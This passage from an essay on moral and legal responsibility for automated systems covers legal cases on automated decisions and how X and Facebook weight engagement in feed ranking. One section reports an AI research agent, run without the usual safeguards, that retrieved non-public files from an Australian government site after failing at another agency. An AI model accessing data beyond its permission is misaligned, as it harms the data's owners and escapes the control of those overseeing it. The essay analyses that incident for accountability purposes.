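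The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible is strongest for harms of a kind that no competent developer had any reason to consider. If blame requires knowing about a harm, or at least being able to foresee it, no one is to blame for such harms. Baum and colleagues argue that somebody still has to answer for them. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, and nobody has that opportunity at the time if the harm is unforeseeable. Following earlier work by Kiener, Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against harms of that type.

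The reply works for an unforeseeable instance of a familiar type, such as an email agent that leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody had imagined. It is less convincing if the type was new, because nobody could have taken precautions against it. Even then, it is reasonable to expect the organisation running the system to explain what happened, because it has the records and the person harmed needs to know. The Blog of the APA article suggests that developers and users should also apologise and help put things right, as parents do when their child breaks something.

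Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how we describe it. Anyone can foresee that a credit model will refuse some people who would have repaid, even though no one can foresee that it will refuse a particular baker next Tuesday. To decide who is to blame, we need a description that a careful developer could have acted on. The lift manufacturer didn't need to foresee the executive's missed meeting, only that someone might wait too long, and a five-minute limit would have dealt with that. The number of unforeseeable harms also falls with experience, because once one becomes public, other companies can no longer say that nobody could have imagined it.

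### An agent on an Australian government portal

In June 2026, during an internal test by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, an AI agent retrieved non-public files from an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and on 10 September the company told the agency that runs Medicare.

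In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, "We should have handled our responsibilities better," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He accepted fault for how people at OpenAI responded to the incident, saying their response had not been good enough, but called the agent's breach accidental.

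OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told the agency. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The delay had nothing to do with learning machines, so premise 2 is irrelevant and OpenAI can be blamed for it in the ordinary way.

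The argument for a gap bears on the breach itself, since there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI chose or predicted it. But the breach looks like a foreseeable type of harm. The agent was running without the typical safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI presumably expects some trouble without those safeguards, although they might not have prevented this breach. The agent had also tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency before it turned to the Medicare site, so closer monitoring might have stopped it in time. Under the tracking condition, the agent responded to the reason for its task, finding figures on medical spending, but not to the wider reason that researchers should stay out of files they have no permission to open.

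It is harder to say which people were at fault. Someone decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards, and someone decided how closely to monitor it. Kwon apologized on behalf of the company but didn't say who they were or what they knew, so the problem of many hands remains.

By November, nobody had been legally punished. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. If so, the lack of charges shows little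 about whether anyone was morally to blame.

The government's review of the incident recommended that agencies consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Like the reply to premise 1, the proposal concerns the precautions a company took, not whether it foresaw the particular act. It would cover known defects and foreseeable types of harm, but a company that had taken every reasonable step would not be guilty if something unforeseeable happened.

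There was also nearly a public accountability gap, since Parliament could question OpenAI about the breach only because the company had chosen to disclose it. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not told it. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that reporting such incidents was up to them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian government plans to make such reports compulsory.

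## How organisations and vendors answer for automated decisions

A court can order someone to pay for a machine's mistake without deciding whether anyone was morally to blame. The victim can therefore have a remedy even where there is a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, but the court still has to connect the machine's output to a person or an organisation. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan because it has mixed up two applicants' debts. A court might treat the refusal as the bank's own act, as if a manager had signed it. It might instead ask whether the bank, or the company that built the system, was careless in designing, testing or supervising it. Under strict liability, one of them would have to pay even if it had been careful.

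### A tax letter that nobody had read

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer who handled the request had the authority to do this but thought he didn't. After speaking to both men, he typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The program generated a letter, which went out before he read it. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January and described this figure as including interest.

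Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The payment was about $318,000 less than his account had shown, and in 2016 the office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), he argued that the office had already used its power in 2014 to cancel the interest and could not use it again. His case depended on whether the letter amounted to a decision.

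Two of the three judges held that it did not. In their view, making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, and the judges agreed that its most natural meaning was that $839,115.43 would settle the whole debt. But no one, including the officer, had reached a conclusion about the interest, so the office had made no decision on it.

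Justice Kerr disagreed, because an officer with the necessary authority had done his job in the normal way and sent a letter that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr compared him with an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. He thought the office should not be able to disown either letter. He also argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change with technology, since government departments already use automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Some statutes deal with this explicitly. Under a 2011 Australian law on business names, for example, a computer program's decision can stand as the agency's own.

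The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare, which Kerr doubted. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

Under the majority's test, Pintarich lost the protection of a decision because no human had thought about the interest. This is an odd result, since Article 22 of the GDPR gives people extra rights when no human is involved in a decision. The same test might help other people. Someone who received an automated penalty, for example, could argue that no official had ever decided to impose it. Either way, it would be simpler for a statute to specify in advance whose decision a program's output is than for a court to look for a mental process years later.

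The ruling may be narrower than it looks. The majority accepted that their description of a decision might not fit every legal issue, and the officer had meant to write something different from what the program produced. It is less clear how they would have ruled on a system the office had designed to decide on its own.

Pintarich might have done better by arguing that he had a contract with the tax office, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. He tried to add both arguments during the appeal. The judges refused to allow them because the office would probably have run its case differently if he had raised them at the start.

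### A chatbot's advice about refunds

A Canadian traveller who had relied on a chatbot's answer was more successful. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights for C$1,630.36 and applied well within the 90 days. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

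In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain this argument, but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took it to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost.

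Rivers treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, but because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt also had to show that the airline had been careless and that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and didn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page, and from the airline's failure to explain it. A company with records of thorough testing might have a better defence.

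Steve Hedley, an academic lawyer, cautioned in an email to colleagues that the ruling was a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). But its main point, that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, is hard to dispute. If a company were responsible for what its employees said but not for what its chatbot said, it would have a reason to use the chatbot for the questions the chatbot was most likely to get wrong.

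Moffatt and Pintarich each spent money because of a message that no human had checked. The Australian judges had to decide whether an official had used a legal power, so they considered whether a person had reached a conclusion. Rivers had to decide whether Air Canada had carelessly misled a customer. An organisation can do that, and owe money for it, even if no one there chose the words.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

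A legal claim can depend on what a party knew, even when the party's computer acted without notifying anyone. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered 13 cryptocurrency trades that two computer programs made with each other in April 2017.

Quoine ran a trading platform, and its own program placed most of the standing offers that kept the market going. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program to match, so the program lost access to prices on other exchanges. As a result, the platform's software treated two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, as unlikely to be able to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available on the platform.

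The seller was B2C2, a trading company. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written its program to use a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether whenever the platform had too few offers to work from. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which were worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin each. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible.

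Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But B2C2 and the customers learned of these trades only after their computers had made them, so it was unclear whose knowledge the court should examine.

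The majority examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. Both programs were deterministic: they always produced the same output from the same input, so their actions could be traced to the programmers' instructions. The judges asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trade. Otherwise, someone who discovered that a program was profiting from other people's mistakes could leave it running and claim ignorance.

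The trial judge found that Boonen had set the price partly to keep the program working when there were no other offers, and that he had not been targeting mistaken buyers. The majority added that the customers had been mistaken about how reliably the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

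The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if they had known what was happening. He had little doubt that they would have recognised a malfunction, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He pointed out that a mouse could have caused the same trades by eating through a cable. Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and did not think that people who trade through them agree to be bound by the results of an obvious malfunction.

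Mance's test would have prevented B2C2 from keeping a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without anyone looking at a deal before it was made, and had not bargained for a right to review it. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but the court found no term in the contract that let it do so. The majority's rule gives a platform a strong reason to write such a term properly, while Mance's rule better protects people who could not have negotiated one.

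The majority's approach is harder to apply to a program that learns, because what the programmer had in mind may reveal little about what the program does a year later. But the judges asked about a type of mistake rather than 13 particular trades, and they were willing to consider the knowledge of whoever runs a program as well as whoever wrote it. A court could ask a bank whose credit model learns what kinds of error the bank knew about and what it did once it knew.

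### Workday and the employers who use it

Air Canada had to answer for a chatbot on its own website, and B2C2 had written its own program. Many organisations buy their systems instead, so the vendor and the deployer can each blame the other. An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, may help determine how far a vendor is responsible for what its customers do with its software.

Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's recruiting software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software filtered him out because he is Black, disabled and over 40 (Black Enterprise, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, 2026). In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It said in a statement that the tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control of the process (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out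 older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

SCHUFA made much the same defence in Europe when it argued that it only supplied scores to lenders. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency", a type of business that American discrimination law covers. He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent, and in July Lin let this claim go ahead (Law and the Workplace, 2024). She reasoned that, on Mobley's account, employers had delegated to Workday's software their traditional function of rejecting applicants or moving them on to an interview.

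Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a tool advances 30% of applicants under 40 but only 20% of equally qualified older ones. The older applicants can challenge this difference without proving that anyone at Workday wanted to exclude them. This makes disparate impact much better suited to software than a rule that depends on motive.

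Under the agent theory, a vendor's responsibility depends on how much of the work its customers have handed over. Software that rejects applicants before any recruiter sees them does far more of the employer's job than software that produces a score recruiters only glance at while reading every application. The theory does not excuse employers, since they chose to delegate.

It also makes sense to ask who could have prevented a particular harm. The plaintiffs say Workday's algorithms rely on signs such as gaps in employment, which can disadvantage some legally protected groups. If the model marks people down for such gaps at every company that uses it, the vendor is best placed to notice the pattern and can retrain the model. If one employer sets the software to reject everyone who has been out of work for six months, that employer is mainly responsible, though the vendor may share some responsibility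 if it offered the setting without a warning.

The case began in 2023 and is still at an early stage. Workday again asked for claims to be dismissed, and in June 2026 Lin rejected most of that request. She allowed claims under California law even from people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday had designed and operated the tools from its California headquarters. The lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, stress that this was not a final ruling on whether the claims are true.

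In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that the case was too expensive and complex for people to bring one by one. Workday opposed the request on 10 November. It also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. She had provisionally allowed that claim to proceed as a group action in May 2025.

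Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post about the filings, describes the three features in dispute. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built them and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, so no single answer could cover all the applicants. Judge Lin plans to hold a hearing in March, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

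Workday may be right that its customers use the software in different ways. But if the applicants can't sue together, each has to find out what happened to their own application, and Workday and the employers hold the evidence. Experts cited by Boursorama suggest that there have been few such lawsuits because many applicants don't know that employers use AI. A vendor could therefore pay nothing even if it were legally liable for thousands of rejections.

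### Paying without proof of fault

Strict liability removes one of the victim's difficulties, having to prove that someone was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends it to software by treating software as a product, and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. A company that sells defective software may therefore have to pay for the harm the software causes, even if nobody can show which engineer made the mistake or that a more careful company would have caught it. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. People whose claims fall outside the product rules will still depend largely on national law.

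The best argument for strict liability is that the company usually knows far more about its system than the people it harms. Suppose a program wrongly cuts off 20 customers a year, costing each €5,000, and a €60,000 repair would reduce the number to five. If the company has to compensate everyone, the repair saves it €75,000 in compensation in the first year, so it has a reason to make it. If it has to compensate only those who can prove carelessness, and one in four can, it pays €25,000 and saves money that year by leaving the fault alone. The customers then recover only a quarter of the €100,000 they lose each year.

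Nissenbaum pointed out that strict liability also spares victims from having to find out who was at fault. The bank can compensate the applicant whose debts it mixed up and then argue with the vendor, which it is much better equipped to do than she is.

Critics object that it is unfair to make a company pay when it did everything it reasonably could, and that the cost may keep useful systems off the market. If the makers of the lung cancer program that Matthias described had to pay for every false alarm, they might withdraw it, and they would not have to pay for the cancers that then went unnoticed. This is a good reason to be careful about which harms a strict rule covers, but a weaker reason to leave the losses with the patients, since a health service that benefits from the program could share the cost among everyone who uses it.

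A strict rule also needs some way to tell when a system has gone wrong. This is easy if a bank has used another person's debts, but much harder if it refuses applicants who have a 15% risk of default, because 85 of every 100 would have repaid. The bank made no mistake about the risk, and a rule that compensated all 85 would in effect forbid it to use a cut-off at 11.1%. For a product, the law has to decide what counts as a defect, so the dispute is still partly about how good the system should have been, even though nobody needs to prove fault.

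Compensation doesn't establish who was to blame. A company that ignored warnings and one that tested its software thoroughly might pay the same amount for the same harm. If the payments are small compared with its profits, the careless company may treat them as a business cost. Regulators can still fine the company, and the company can discipline the managers who ignored the warnings, but both require someone to investigate what those managers knew.

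A victim who receives money may still not get an explanation. Moffatt got C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, but the tribunal's decision does not explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. A company that can close a case by paying may prefer not to investigate the cause, especially if the findings would help the next person to sue. The law therefore has to require records and explanations separately from compensation, as the GDPR does for people seriously affected by an automated decision.

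## How an engagement-ranked feed decides what people see

When someone opens a social media app, software picks a few dozen posts from the millions available and puts them in order. The user sees the result immediately, before any employee has seen it. The largest platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies, reposts and watch time. These platforms build and run their own feeds, so unlike Workday and its customers, they can't blame a vendor or a customer for the results.

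X, which was Twitter until 2023, is the best-documented example because it has published much of its ranking code.

### From millions of posts to 35

X's default feed is called "For You". When a user opens it, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and machine learning finds the rest elsewhere on the site, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the company's own description of the code. To find posts by strangers, the software represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and looks for posts that match the user well. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's AI-assisted guide to the code, explains that the user's list reflects both a lasting profile and recent behaviour. This first step produces a few thousand candidates.

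The system also removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site).

A model then estimates how this user will react to each remaining post. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and xAI adapted it from its language model Grok-1. JOPR counts about sixty predictions per post, including the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, block its author or report it, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it.

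A formula combines these predictions into one score, and further rules adjust it. The 50 highest-scoring posts go through a last check for content that X restricts, and the user receives 35 of them. The software may then move posts so that an advertisement doesn't appear next to something unsuitable.

The platform records what the user does with those 35 posts, and its engineers use such records to retrain the model. The posts people reply to this week therefore affect what they and others see later. Like a bank's lending records, the platform's records are incomplete, because it learns how people react only to posts it has shown them. X partly makes up for this by testing posts it knows little about. In the August 2026 code, it could lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place in a user's feed, if fewer than 1,000 people had seen the post.

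### How likes and replies become a score

The basic formula is short:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The model produces the probabilities, and the weights set how much each action counts. Twitter published its weights in 2023. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the updated list gave a like 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. X has since changed these numbers, but they make a simple example.

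Suppose the system compares two posts for one user and considers only these three actions. Post A is a pleasant photograph that the user will probably scroll past or like. Post B is a provocative opinion that she is less likely to like but more likely to reply to.

| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score if a reply counts 13.5 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
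| Post B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.585 | 0.085 |

With the 2023 weights, post A gets 0.1 for likes, 0.02 for reposts and 0.0675 for replies. Post B gets only 0.025 for likes but 0.54 for replies, so it ranks higher with a quarter of the expected likes. If the reply weight is 1, A ranks higher, and the two posts tie when the weight is about 2.14. The posts, the user and the model's predictions stay the same when the weight changes, just as the applicant's 15% risk of default stayed the same when the bank moved its cut-off.

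The number 13.5 was quite new. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives figures from an earlier version of the file. In that version, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author responded to was worth 75.

A platform may give an action a high weight because the action is rare, not because the platform values it highly. People reply to posts much less often than they like them, so if both actions had the same weight, replies would hardly affect the order. Part of the weight makes up for this rarity, and the rest reflects what the company wants. Outsiders can't easily separate the two without knowing how common each action is.

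### What X released in 2026, and what it kept

In January 2026 X published code for a new feed-ranking system built around a Grok-based model. X claimed to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", according to the PPC Land article *X's algorithm source code drops*. The old system relied on many signals that engineers chose by hand, while the new model learns from users' past behaviour which signals matter.

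The January code did not make clear what X was aiming for. On 13 August X added the weights it actually used, along with the code for filtering posts and training the model. Antipov lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere. With these weights, post B would still score higher than post A, by 0.245 to 0.145.

The weights for unwelcome actions are negative and much larger in size. Tapping "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234. The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this viewer will take the action, and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Some readers mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. X said that the average chance of a report is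 more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* praised the 2023 formula for apparently ignoring how long people pause on a post, since people can't help staring at trashy content that they would never repost. The 2026 formula counts that time, giving each predicted second of attention a weight of 0.004. If the prediction enters the sum in plain seconds, 25 seconds add 0.1, as much as a 20% chance of a like.

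The August code also shows that X still uses hand-written rules to adjust the model's results, though it may have removed most of the rules that fed into the model. After adding up a post's score, the system multiplies it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. If several posts come from the same author, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down towards 25%. Another step spaces out similar posts.

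X did not release the programs that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it feared that spammers would learn to evade them (Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). *What's missing*, an anonymous set of notes on the release, adds that X also withheld the trained model's parameters, the auction that selects advertisements and several of the cut-offs for restricting posts. If those notes are right, outsiders can calculate a post's score from its predicted probabilities but can't see what X's model predicts for a real user.

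Outsiders can't easily check that the published code is what X runs, as several commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out. X let outside specialists review the code before publication, which gives some reassurance about its quality but doesn't show which settings are in use on a given day.

The settings also go out of date. In December, Mick, an X user who studies each release with the help of an AI model, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in several steps, which he describes as a heavier penalty. However, only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. A "not interested" weighed as much as 86 likes in August and 79 in December, so the penalty had become lighter relative to a like, though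 heavier relative to copying a link, which still counted 20. It would be difficult to tell from the weights alone what X was trying to achieve.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Other large platforms describe similar systems, but their main public explanations leave out the weights. Adam Mosseri, the head of Meta's Instagram, wrote in 2023 that the platform looks most closely at five predictions when ranking its feed: how likely a user is to spend a few seconds on a post, comment on it, like it, share it and tap on the profile photo. TikTok explained in 2020 that it treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest and being in the same country as the video's creator as a weak one.

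YouTube also tries to measure whether people were glad they watched. Cristos Goodrow, who was then in charge of its recommendations, wrote in 2021 that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer these surveys, so a model predicts how everyone else would have responded. A video that keeps people watching but annoys them should therefore rank lower than it would if YouTube counted only minutes watched, but Goodrow did not say how much weight the ratings carry.

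These accounts are a few years old, and the companies may have changed their systems since. They are also too general for anyone to repeat the calculation for posts A and B. They show that Instagram considers comments, but not whether a comment counts twice or thirty times as much as a like.

### Where people still decide

Before anyone trains a model, managers choose its objective, which might be more time on the app, more conversation or better survey answers. That choice determines which actions the model learns to predict. An expert at a German media research institute argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) that X's owner, Elon Musk, no longer needs to tell programmers to favour the political right, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform and populists are good at provoking anger. The published code can't prove this because X didn't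 release the model's weights, which contain what it has learned. But if the expert is right, people made the relevant decision when they set the model to predict reactions without accounting for what kind of reaction each one was.

Staff also set the weights, and in July 2026 X changed one of them. Nikita Bier, its head of product at the time, announced a boost for posts from "mutuals", people who follow each other. He said the system had been missing information about mutuals, so users' replies came from strangers and felt like a "battleground" (Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026)). In August he gave another reason for the change, saying X had known that when users replied angrily to a post, the system showed them more posts of that kind, and that the reply prediction contributed to this more than anything else (Engadget's *Study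 finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

Bier called the change a 15-fold boost. JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to the normal reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Suppose post A comes from a friend and post B from a stranger. With the normal reply weight, A scores 0.145. B scores 0.245, which falls to about 0.184 because the user doesn't follow its author, but B still ranks higher. With a reply weight of 20 for friends, A scores 0.22 and ranks first. Bier said the change had greatly reduced such posts, while Engadget's reporter saw no improvement in his own feed. Neither a company's claim nor one person's feed is good evidence of the change's effect.

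Other rules decide which posts are eligible. For posts from strangers only, X uses a spam filter that catches as much spam as possible but raises more false alarms. Someone at X evidently judged that letting spam through is worse than wrongly hiding a stranger's post, but not as bad as wrongly hiding a friend's. X also wrote a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections to comply with the country's electoral law. By December, according to Mick, X was labelling posts that fish for replies so that their predicted replies would no longer count. He could not confirm that the last switch for this rule was on.

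Platforms usually test a change before they adopt it. In an A/B test, a randomly chosen group of users gets the new version and everyone else keeps the old one. The company can compare how much each group posts, replies or returns to the app. Suppose a higher reply weight produces 3% more replies and 2% more reports. A manager still has to decide whether the extra replies are worth the extra reports. What the company chooses to measure also affects which changes it adopts, because a harm that nobody measures can't count against a change.

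Employees can also favour particular posts or people. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's own posts by 1,000 after he complained that too few people saw them. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a blog post, noted that the code Twitter released the next month contained special labels for Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to gather statistics, and the company removed them. At TikTok, staff could "heat" a video to give it a set number of views, according to internal documents that Forbes described in January 2023. Leaving aside the disputed labels, a person chose who or what would get more attention in both cases, and the formula applied that choice.

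### Facebook and the angry reaction

Facebook's records show in more detail what staff knew about a ranking weight and what they could do about it. In January 2018 the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions".

Staff had to turn this phrase into numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that a like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or simple reshare for five, and a substantial comment for 30. The aim was reasonable, since a comment from a friend probably matters more to people than a like. But the formula could not reliably distinguish a friendly conversation from a quarrel, so a long argument under a post could also count as very meaningful.

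According to The Washington Post, which reported on the documents in October 2021, Facebook had treated each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes since 2017. If those points multiplied predicted probabilities, as X's weights do, a post with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of an angry reaction would score 0.17, slightly more than the 0.15 for a post with a 15% chance of a like and no chance of an angry reaction. If angry reactions counted for nothing, the first post would score 0.02.

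A Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2018 the company cut the weight of an emoji reaction from five likes to four. By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and graphic violence and used Facebook as much as before.

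Nobody at Facebook could have predicted which post would infuriate which user, but the employee had warned of this type of harm, the 2019 research confirmed it, and the company could change the weight. Under the control and knowledge conditions from the first section, the people who kept the weight positive after 2019 are responsible for that choice, whether or not they deserve blame for it. A possible defence is that people also react angrily to news of a massacre or a corrupt official, and a zero weight gives such news less reach. Whether that justified keeping the weight positive depends on how the harms compared, which Facebook had the data to investigate.

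The individuals are harder to name. The researchers who found the problem generally couldn't fix it, because product managers and executives approved launches. The Wall Street Journal described notes from a 2020 meeting about another proposal, to stop boosting posts that were predicted to be reshared widely. According to the notes, Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch it broadly if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. In that case at least, the documents show who made the trade-off and which measure he was protecting.

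### One ranking and the system behind it

A single ranking is a fully automated decision, though it is less clear whether it also meets the conditions of Article 22, since one ordering of posts rarely has a serious effect on anybody. Moderators examine some posts, and an employee may boost one, but they make these decisions for many users at once, and none of them reviews the 35 posts that a particular user is about to see. The user influences the feed by following, muting and replying, but sees the order only after the system has set it.

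Employees cannot review every ranking at this scale. If 100 million people each open a feed ten times a day, the system produces a billion rankings. An employee who spent ten seconds on each could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the platform would need about 347,000 employees working every day. Ten seconds is not enough to read 35 posts, let alone the thousands of candidates that the system rejected. Five-minute reviews would require more than ten million employees, and users would wait five minutes for a feed.

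More staff wouldn't solve the problem. A loan officer can phone an employer to check an applicant's income, but a reviewer can't check whether a stranger would rather see her cousin's holiday or a report on a flood. To guess sensibly, the reviewer would have to read through the user's past behaviour, which most users would find intrusive. The reviewer would also need a rule for weighing entertainment against news, so the company would still have to decide how much each should count.

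People do choose the objective, weights, filters and tests for the system as a whole, and these decisions are few enough to consider carefully. Facebook could learn what effect the angry reaction was having by comparing large groups of posts and users, without looking at a billion feeds. A platform can also have people examine a random sample of feeds, or test a proposed weight on old data before any user sees the result. These checks can reveal a pattern that affects millions of people, such as the one Bier described at X, but they do not mean that a person has decided what any one user sees.

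People design the ranking system, but they don't intend everything it shows. The model learns from what users do, and some of the results surprise the people who built it. When post B appears above post A in one user's feed, the platform may be able to explain little beyond the two scores. If posts like B keep ranking higher across the whole site, its staff can find out why and change the weight given to replies. A platform that has the figures and leaves the weight unchanged has made a decision about all those feeds, even though nobody has looked at any one of them.

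## What feed ranking changes and how far users choose it

For the platform, ranking a feed is a fully automated decision, but users still decide what to read. They can scroll past a post, mute its author or close the app. From their side, the ranking looks more like decision support, because it recommends posts and they can override it. If so, users may share responsibility for how the feed affects them, as a loan officer shares responsibility for a refusal she approved.

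### The case for holding users responsible

Users supply much of the information the ranking depends on when they follow accounts and like or reply to posts. Someone who follows twenty angry commentators can expect to see a lot of angry posts.

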